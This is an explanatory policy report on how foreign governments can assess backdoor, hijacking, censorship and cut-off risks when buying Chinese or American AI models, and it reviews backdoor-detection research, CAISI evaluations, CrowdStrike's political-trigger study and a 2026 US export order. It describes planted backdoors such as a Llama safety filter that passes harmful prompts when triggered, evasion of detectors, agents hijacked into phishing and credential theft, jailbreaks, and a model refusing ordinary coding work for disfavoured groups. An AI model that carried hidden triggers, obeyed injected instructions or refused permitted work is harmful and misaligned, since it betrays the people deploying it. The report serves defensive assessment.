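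*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that does not require the auditor to guess the behaviour. The auditor takes a second public model that they believe is clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts do not contain the trigger, the second model does not learn the planted behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for the ones on which they differ most.

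All eight backdoored models in the trial scored at least 7 standard deviations above the normal level on prompts with their triggers. Related prompts also scored high. One model's trigger required an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored about 6. This helps auditors, who might think to ask about a popular book but would be unlikely to guess the exact trigger. The method helps much less when the trigger is a random string, which has no related topics. It also ranks prompts for a person to examine, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with that of Microsoft's scanner.

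| Method | Models tested | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models; flagged 0 of 13 clean ones | Triggers with varied responses |
| Candidate search by Hughes and colleagues | 1 billion to 70 billion | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 settings | The trigger must be among the candidates |
| Imitation model by Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 billion to 9 billion | All 8 backdoored models reacted strongly to their triggers | Triggers with no related topics |

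Attackers can try to evade these methods, but doing so can weaken the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model to resemble a clean one, its warning signal fell as low as 86th among 518 groups of prompts, but by then the backdoor worked only 13 percent of the time. Hughes and colleagues found a similar trade-off for backdoors that switched off refusals. Backdoors that changed the tone of the model's answers were easier to disguise.

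A monitor can also watch for planted behaviour while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites tests on sleeper-agent models in which a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, gave triggered prompts a higher risk score than ordinary ones in more than 99 percent of comparisons. The classifier detects misbehaviour as it happens, even if no one has found the trigger. The ministry could run such a monitor only where it has access to the model's internal activity.

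The biggest uncertainty for a buyer of DeepSeek is whether these tests work on a model that large. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the largest model in *ToxScreen* and 48 times as many as the largest in Microsoft's trial. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B for political censorship. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics produced a clear signal in Qwen, about 5 standard deviations above normal, and a marginal one in DeepSeek. Both signals were weaker than those from most of the planted backdoors. The researchers warn that the comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

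### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

The most prominent public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Recent NIST pages call it CAISSI, after the government's switch from "AI" to "SI". In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

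| Test | DeepSeek | American comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking: obeying malicious instructions placed in the agent's data | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey | Average of the frontier models |
| Jailbreaking: answering overtly malicious requests after a common trick | R1-0528 answered 94% | 8% |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | Baseline |

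Hijacking is the most serious of these problems for the health ministry. If its chatbot can read incoming email and look up appointments, a criminal could email it an instruction to forward patients' details, and a weak model might obey. In CAISI's simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and copied out login credentials. But the attacker is usually an outsider who has found a general weakness. DeepSeek would not need to have planned the weakness and would gain no special access from it. Jailbreaking is mainly a danger to other people, because the user is the one trying to misuse the model.

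The third result is evidence of political bias. This is a defect in a model used by a school or a newsroom, though the ministry might never notice it in questions about vaccinations. None of the three results is evidence of a backdoor, and the benchmarks are a poor way to find one because they do not test for rare triggers.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This political use is a reason to look for independent tests, but the gap between 94 and 8 percent is too large to dismiss as spin. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so other researchers can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks.

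Later evaluations suggest that the problems depend on the model and, for censorship, on the language. In December 2025 CAISI reported that when it asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in Chinese, the answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. The model showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. An Egyptian ministry that tested it only in Arabic might conclude that it was almost uncensored, while a Malaysian agency serving Chinese speakers would see much more censorship. A buyer can find this kind of censorship in an afternoon, but only by testing in every language its users speak.

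CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) weakens the idea that Chinese models are inherently easy to hijack. In July 2026 CAISI tried the best of 31 public attacks against GLM-5.2 in several simulated office tasks, and none succeeded. The model also withstood more attempts by an automated attacker than other open-weight models did, but fewer than closed American models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' additional filters switched on, so part of their lead may come from those filters rather than the models themselves.

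GLM-5.2 did worse at refusing dangerous work. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. In a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 also attempted exploit development and offensive cyber operations. These findings concern misuse by users and are little evidence of whether a model might act against a ministry that uses it.

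CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, but found it cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It did not test security, so a buyer cannot assume that V4 Pro has the security problems CAISI found in R1-0528, or that DeepSeek has fixed them.

### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive words

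The finding that looks most like a backdoor comes from the American security company CrowdStrike. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether irrelevant political details affect the code that a model writes. The researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and changed only the description of the customer, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system based in Tibet. They used 121 descriptions and sent each prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model. A second language model then graded the code for security flaws.

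Without the added words, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose by nearly half, to 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate trial, CrowdStrike asked the model to build a website for a Uyghur community group. The site looked complete but had no working login check, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. A request for a football fan club's website produced less severe flaws.

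The evidence for a real effect is fairly good, though its size is uncertain. Each description produced 250 answers, so the Tibetan figure represents 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. Chance alone would make a few of the 121 descriptions look unusual, but it is less likely to explain why so many of those involve subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The grading model's judgments matched a human expert's on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Its mistakes would mostly affect all descriptions equally, unless the political words in the code also influenced the grader.

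CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could affect unrelated tasks. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models and call them emergent misalignment. A saboteur would also have little reason to choose this design, because the effect is small and unreliable, and the words that trigger it are among the first that a suspicious tester would try.

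DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program and then refused to produce the code. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the name is misleading because the behaviour is censorship built into the weights, and nobody in China can use it to switch off a ministry's copy remotely.

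For a Tibetan charity or a Uyghur business, the cause of the flaws matters less than the flaws themselves, because an attacker can exploit an open administration page whatever the cause. The cause matters more to a government deciding whether to ban a supplier, because a careless supplier can correct its training, whereas one that plants a backdoor will try to hide the next one better.

### The same questions for American models

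Lutnick said of the DeepSeek evaluation that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A minister in Malaysia or Kenya could say the same about American AI. No public test has shown a deliberate backdoor in a leading American model either, but foreign buyers have fewer ways to check. American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, and buyers who can reach a model only through an online service cannot use Microsoft's scanner or the other methods that depend on internal activity. The American and British governments have tested some of these models before release, but most buyers in third countries have no similar access.

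American models can also be backdoored. Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors in Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute's OLMo, as well as in Alibaba's Qwen. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to act as a safety filter with a hidden trigger. It labelled 96 percent of harmful prompts as safe when the trigger was present and 8 percent when it was not. The researchers had to alter the released models to plant the backdoors, so the results do not show whether the companies' own versions contain any. A government that obtained a company's cooperation, or an employee who acted alone, could in principle plant a backdoor before release.

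Tests for political bias also need a fairer comparison. Uren (2025), in a Lawfare newsletter, covered the CrowdStrike study under a headline that accused both DeepSeek and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, of toeing the party line. CrowdStrike tested Western models with the same descriptions, but its political examples were mostly subjects sensitive to Beijing. A matching test would describe customers that Washington distrusts, such as a hospital in Iran or a bank in Cuba, and check whether American models write worse code for them. A buyer can run that test through an ordinary account because it requires only the models' answers, not their weights, though finding a rare trigger that way would be far harder.

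Open-weight American models are easier to inspect than closed ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of CAISI's comparison models, can be downloaded, so a ministry could scan it as it would a Chinese model. A country's choice is therefore often between an open model it can examine and a more capable closed one it must take largely on trust.

### Running open weights locally or calling a foreign service

DeepSeek offers both an online service and weights that anyone can download, but the American debate often treats them as one product. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) alleges that the company's app sends users' data to China. That would be a serious problem for a health ministry whose citizens typed their symptoms into the app. The ministry could avoid it by running the downloaded model on its own servers or on those of a cloud company it trusted more.

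| Question for the ministry | Open weights on its own servers | A foreign developer's service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the questions? | The ministry and its contractors | The developer, and possibly its government |
| Who can change the model? | The ministry | The developer, without the ministry's knowledge |
| Can experts scan the weights? | Yes | No |
| Does planted behaviour remain? | Yes | Yes |
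| Who runs filters and fixes flaws? | The ministry | The developer |

Running a model locally also makes testing more useful. Results from January still apply in June if the buyer keeps the same file and settings. A hosted model may change after testing, and the developer could give one customer different answers from everyone else. CAISI tested downloaded copies for its report on GLM-5.2, so it warns that its results might differ from those of the developers' online services, especially for security and safeguards.

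A local copy is not automatically isolated. Microsoft points out that an attacker can hide ordinary malware in a model's files, which may run when someone loads the model, though standard security software can look for it. The danger is greater when the ministry connects the model to other systems. The agent in *SilentCall* leaked credentials by making an extra call with one of its software tools, and it could do the same from a local server if the network allowed the connection. A chatbot that can only display text to a citizen has much less opportunity to leak data than an agent with access to email, patient records and the internet.

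Running a model well also takes skill. A large developer can watch for new attacks and add filters for all its customers at once, while the ministry would have to hire people to do this or pay a contractor. If the ministry has only a few technicians, a well-run foreign service may protect it better from ordinary criminals, even though it gives the foreign developer more power. The decision depends on which threat the ministry considers more likely and how sensitive its data is.

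The ministry could sensibly run its chatbot about clinics and vaccinations on an open-weight model hosted on domestic servers, blocking all outgoing connections except those it needs. It could scan the weights and test the model in local languages, including with politically sensitive words unrelated to health. A programmer should review any code the model writes. These measures would not rule out a well-hidden trigger, but they would limit what a triggered model could reach.

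## The 2026 withdrawal of American models and the risk of being cut off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. The public model, Fable, stayed offline until 1 July. Some American organisations regained access to the other, Mythos, a few days earlier. Customers reached the models through online services that Anthropic could switch off, so the order did not depend on a backdoor. Several protections that foreign buyers usually ask for, including data centres in their own countries and contractual guarantees, would not have kept the models running.

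### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Users in France, Britain, Japan and the United States lost access. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a health ministry whose chatbot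 ran on Fable could have switched to an older Claude model that evening if its contractor had prepared for it.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

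Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks, after a fairly narrow fix, which suggests the problem was limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

### Is using a model an export?

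Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used that rule to require a licence for every foreigner.

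The letter also treated access to a hosted model as an export. Fable's users receive answers from the model but never get its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone does not count as releasing it. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them, a process called distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because, under the export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out the source code from the program.

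Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The models had already been offline for 11 days, so even a strong case would not have spared a foreign buyer the interruption. BIS's November rule on rented chips avoided the same legal question by placing its conditions on the chips. If Congress passes the remote-access provisions in the defence bill, Commerce may find it easier to defend a future order against a model, though it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item.

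### Restoration and the delay of GPT-5.6

American organisations got Mythos back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the exemption did not cover Fable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners.

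Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so foreign customers got back a slightly more restrictive product. Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It presented these as its own commitments rather than formal licence conditions, but announced them on the day the controls ended.

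OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a milder restriction. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limit. The administration reportedly cleared a broad release on 8 July. Buyers outside the approved group had to wait for the new model, but nobody lost one they were already using. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese developers sell their models abroad.

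The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two cases amount to government licensing of the most powerful models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Ten days later Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI, having seen this, accepted the government's request. "Licensing" is a fair description because refusing a request could bring an export order, though the Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump.

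A normal licensing system, however, has published criteria. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to release it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the answer because its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

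### Why an open cut-off needs no backdoor

A supplier can cut off a customer by no longer answering requests, sending updates or shipping parts. The effect can take minutes or years to appear, depending on what the supplier withdraws.

| What the supplier withdraws | Effect on the buyer | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | The chatbot stops answering | Minutes to hours |
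| A cloud or office account | Applications stop; staff may lose email and files | The same day |
| Software and firmware updates | Machines keep running, but new security flaws stay open and newer models may not work | Weeks to months |
| Spare parts and repairs | Each breakdown permanently reduces capacity | Months to years |
| Licences for new chips | Existing chips keep working, but the buyer cannot expand | At the next order |

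Suppose a ministry owns 100 chips, 5 percent of them fail each year, and it cannot replace them. After five years it would still have about 77, so it would have plenty of time to find another supplier. A kill switch in the chips would remove that time. A data-centre company that is still growing suffers much sooner, as operators in Malaysia did in November 2026 when the servers they had ordered did not arrive.

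Indian buyers had already seen an American company cut off an Indian customer. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft owns 49 percent. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara a few days later, and Nayara's staff lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences in full, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court ruled.

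Neither India nor the United States had imposed sanctions on Nayara. An American company appears to have cut off an Indian customer because of European law, so a buyer needs to know which governments' laws its supplier follows. The case also weakens any European claim that only Washington uses access to technology in this way. Nayara lost office software, not AI, but an AI service sold through the same kind of account would carry the same risk of being cut off.

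### How foreign governments responded

European politicians reacted within days. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology sovereignty, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission asked Washington not to discriminate against partners. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy". The Edge Singapore also reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took the ban as a warning against relying too heavily on certain models. He had already proposed that Canada, Britain, the EU countries, Japan and South Korea share computing resources.

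IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejected the idea that this was a kill switch aimed at Europe. It argued that the government was probably responding to a safety concern and used export controls because no other legal tool was ready. This motive is plausible, and Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A company that verified every customer's identity could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners.

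*Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that on 16 June, four days after the withdrawal, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from Mistral AI, a French developer. The timing suggests that the plan was already under way, since a government can hardly choose and prepare a model in four days. The withdrawal mostly strengthened an existing policy of moving away from American technology. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Parliament had already replaced Google's search engine with a French one, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft.

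According to Grenada Chronicle, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details. Such a scheme might satisfy France or Japan, but it would do little for Kenya or Malaysia and would resemble the tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule.

A country can have AI sovereignty without making every layer of the stack at home. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, accepts that even Europe cannot end all its dependencies. It asks European governments to decide which layers to invest in and where to rely on a dominant supplier. They can either support suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese, which costs more and for now means weaker technology, or buy the best products and remain open to coercion. GPPi expects any American administration to use access "as a carrot and stick" while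 American companies stay ahead.

Two months before the withdrawal, Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had proposed how Washington could address these worries. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises their argument. They think many countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves, and they urge the United States to make four commitments:

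- Security: protect sensitive data, for instance with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it.
- Resilience: build infrastructure that can withstand disruption, without insisting that everything be in one country.
- Openness: offer carefully evaluated open-weight models to countries concerned about sovereignty.
- Partnership: work with credible local companies instead of treating other countries as passive customers.

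Only the third of these commitments would have directly helped in June. Confidential computing stops a cloud company from reading a ministry's records, but the company can still close the ministry's account. Spreading servers across several countries protects against war and power failures, but one order to the supplier can shut them all down. A local partner could keep a service going only if it held the machines, the keys and a model it was free to run.

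### Which remedies would have worked

Running a model in a domestic data centre protects a buyer from being cut off only if the buyer also controls the model. Lutnick's letter covered foreigners wherever they were, so an Emirati ministry using Fable through a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have lost access at the same time as one using servers in Virginia. The domestic data centre would still have protected the ministry's stored data and given it somewhere to run a replacement model.

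Some buyers ask for escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of the software and hands it over if the supplier stops providing it. Escrow can protect buyers if a supplier goes bankrupt, but it works badly against an export order because giving the weights to a foreign ministry would probably need a licence too. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that a conversation with Fable is an export, but considers access to the weights a much clearer case. Storing the copy abroad in advance would not fully solve this, since American rules also cover later transfers within a foreign country. Developers would also hesitate to leave their most valuable files with an outsider, where they might be stolen.

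Contracts have a similar limit, because no company can promise to disobey its own government. They can still protect buyers from a supplier's commercial decisions. A ministry can demand six months' notice before a supplier retires a model, the right to retrieve its data after the account closes, and compensation for lost service. A treaty or other government-to-government agreement could go further and commit the US government to consult before restricting access. Its value would depend on whether future administrations honored it, and American chip rules changed three times between January 2025 and November 2026.

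Open weights give buyers the best protection against being cut off at the model layer. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot control the copies (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have also left the federal government only a narrow legal path to restricting such models. Washington could still order a company not to publish its next version, and buyers would still need chips and security updates.

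The drawback is usually weaker performance. A lag of eight months, like DeepSeek V4 Pro's, matters little for a chatbot that explains clinic opening hours but a lot for a team defending a power grid against attackers who have newer models.

A second supplier protects a ministry from a government cutoff only if the same government cannot stop both suppliers. A ministry that used Claude and kept GPT as a reserve would be protected against a fault at Anthropic but not against Washington, which restricted models from both companies in the same month. Mistral would be a better reserve against that risk. A Chinese model would also be independent of Washington, but using it through the developer's online service would create a new dependence. Malaysia has chosen to deal with both American and Chinese suppliers. For many ministries, a cheaper option is to keep a downloaded open-weight model on their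 own chips and test it twice a year by switching their chatbot to it. The model may be free, but the ministry still has to pay for the chips and for staff who can make the switch.

### Why Washington wants to keep the power

The American case for such a power begins with the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a hostile intelligence service found a reliable way to get the same help from Fable, it could attack many systems before Congress passed a law or a court held a hearing. Advance notice, which foreign customers most want, would give the attacker more time.

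Even critics of the June order accept part of this argument. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and the Center for American Progress agrees that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model. They object to the order's secrecy and the weak evidence behind it. If older models could do everything in the Amazon report, taking Fable away from ordinary users did little for security. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had tried to label it a supply-chain risk, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether security was the only motive.

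The power to withdraw a model also gives Washington leverage in negotiations, but using that power encourages customers to leave. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that the June order labeled allies as adversaries and undermined the administration's plan to export the full American stack. How much business American companies lose will depend on what alternatives customers have. A bank that can fall back on a weaker model for three weeks may still find GPT-6 or a newer Claude worth the risk. An emergency telephone service that cannot go a day without its model has a much stronger reason to avoid hosted services from any country.

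The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The proposal would mainly protect American companies and users, since foreign governments would have no vote. But published criteria would help a foreign ministry judge in advance which of its services depend on a model that Washington might withdraw.

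## The American AI Exports Program and the argument that it lacks a strategy

The American AI Exports Program, now officially the American SI Exports Program, is Washington's main effort to sell the whole AI stack abroad. Companies form groups that can supply every layer, and American officials offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups in November 2026. Critics say the department has never told companies which countries matter most. They fear the program will support sales to rich allies that would have happened anyway and leave large developing countries to Chinese suppliers. The program's rules are more flexible than some critics suggest, but there is little public evidence that Washington has decided which markets to prioritize.

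### From executive order to a menu of 33 packages

Trump created the programme on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. CyberScoop quotes its aim of having "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to launch the programme, and the department announced the launch on the final day, 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the call for proposals was due by the same date. Companies could not apply until the call opened on 1 April 2026, more than five months late.

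Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) from the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports. The agency had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the last applicants could expect an answer by about 20 September. Commerce announced its selections on 16 November.

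The 33 packages have only 19 lead companies because several companies lead more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) names Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among the lead companies. Another is Armada (2026), which calls itself "the Sovereign SI Infrastructure company". This wording suggests that American sellers have noticed that sovereignty appeals to foreign governments.

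*Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes one package in detail. Salesforce, which sells business software, runs the package on its own cloud system and manages the data with Informatica's tools. The AI agents use models from Salesforce and other companies, and customers reach the agents through a Salesforce platform. A foreign government could have bought most of this before the programme existed. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

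### What a package must contain

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing group that can offer a complete stack before it has a buyer. The largest supplier in each layer, measured by value, must be a member, but one company can cover several layers and join several groups. The lead company, or "anchor member", must be American and cannot have a foreign parent.

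The call limits foreign involvement differently in each layer. The strictest limits apply to a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

| Layer | Rule on origin or ownership |
|---|---|
| Hardware, including cloud services | American content should make up at least 51% of the value; the group must disclose anything supplied by a company from a country of concern |
| Data, security and applications | No supplier may be based in a country of concern or controlled from one |
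| Models | Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model |
| Open-weight models | The developer may be foreign if an American company deploys and supports the model, but it may not come from a country of concern |

An American company could therefore build a package around an open-weight model from France's Mistral, but not around one from DeepSeek. Companies from countries of concern also cannot take part as subcontractors or local partners. A health ministry's usual contractor would be excluded if a Chinese company owned most of its shares, but the ownership rule would not exclude it just for using Huawei equipment. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) expects the rules to affect companies outside the programme too, since any company that wants to join will have to check its partners' Chinese connections.

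The requirement that 51 percent of hardware content be American is harder to meet than it looks. The definition is based on manufacturing in the United States, including American parts and assembly, so a chip designed in California but made in Taiwan may earn little credit. If a package has $100 million of hardware, including $60 million of AI chips made in Taiwan, and Commerce treats the full value of the chips as foreign, American content cannot exceed 40 percent. A group that falls short isn't automatically rejected, because Commerce can ask for changes or decide that the package serves the national interest anyway.

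Foreign companies can join a group as ordinary members. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can also supply the models or the largest share of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its home country. For example, an Indian developer could supply the models for a package sold in India but not for one sold in Kenya. This gives a government that wants AI sovereignty a way to include a local company, provided the US Commerce Secretary agrees.

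Commerce then assesses whether the package is in the national interest, considering compliance with the rules, the goals of the executive order, national security and cybersecurity. It doesn't score or rank the applications and has set no limit on how many it can approve. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* give a few examples of possible reasons for refusal, such as a criminal investigation into whether someone linked to a member broke export controls.

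The call comes closest to choosing markets in a short passage on where the packages will go. Each group must name at least one target country or regional bloc and identify its foreign competitors there. A group's case is stronger if the market has proven demand and American officials could influence a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a rival from a country of concern. But Commerce may approve a package for any market.

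### What a selected company and its customer get

A selected group can get introductions to foreign officials, a place at government events, priority in export licensing and referrals to federal lenders. The call offers "one or more" of these, only when American officials think it is in the national interest, and guarantees no licence, loan or sale. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page goes further and advertises "priority access to federal financing", but under the call each lender still applies its own standards.

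Priority in licensing became more valuable three days after the announcement, when BIS's licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries took effect. Priority helps most when the recipient is a local company, because American-owned recipients are exempt from the requirement.

The customer gets less from selection. Selection means that Commerce has reviewed the suppliers' ownership and security plans, but not that anyone has checked whether a health ministry's chatbot answers accurately in the local language or whether the price is fair. It also doesn't protect the ministry from being cut off, and Commerce, which promotes these packages, forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June.

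The call lets a customer choose only some of the layers, so the ministry would not have to buy the full stack. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to form an "on-demand" consortium for a particular sale, and the consortium needs to cover only the layers being sold. A small American company with a good medical chatbot and an interested ministry no longer has to find a chip supplier before applying.

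### The case that Washington overlooked developing countries

Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) made the main criticism in *The Other AI Race*, two days before Trump signed the order. They argued that Washington had put most of its effort into restricting China. It had concentrated its promotion abroad on a few wealthy dictatorships, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and had mostly overlooked a much larger group of countries with growing technological needs and regional influence. They suggested starting with Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, where American companies already had some business.

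They worried that many customers would settle for a Chinese product that was cheaper and good enough. A Chinese model running on Huawei chips can handle routine work in a school or a government office, and switching later would be expensive. They did not think China was ahead, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned 59 percent of the world's hyperscale data-centre capacity.

Lu and Winter-Levy's evidence on prices is stronger than their evidence on downloads and languages. Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release, but users can easily delete an app, so downloads are weak evidence of lasting dependence. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, while Meta lists 12 for Llama 4, but Lu and Winter-Levy admit that Alibaba may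 simply be bolder in its marketing.

Critics who say the program lacks a strategy propose that the US government concentrate on a handful of countries and on two layers of the AI stack, cloud services and models. American officials would help companies connect new data centres to local needs, such as healthcare and education, and federal lenders would offer cheaper loans. For each strong Chinese open-weight model, American companies would release one at least as good, while keeping their most advanced models closed.

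In return, the buyer's government would help enforce export controls and meet security standards for data centres. Local companies receiving large numbers of chips would remove Chinese networking equipment and cut financial ties with American adversaries. Washington could also press for limits on Huawei products in the public sector. Lu and Winter-Levy present these demands as modest compared with asking a country to break with China altogether. They are modest for a new data centre, but a government whose telephone network runs on Huawei equipment could find it expensive to replace even the sensitive parts, and would expect help paying for it.

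Large countries are also the most likely to keep dealing with both the United States and China, as Lu and Winter-Levy accept. They argue that Washington could insist on exclusive partners, but might then have to settle for countries like Costa Rica and Uruguay, which have much less influence than Indonesia or Nigeria.

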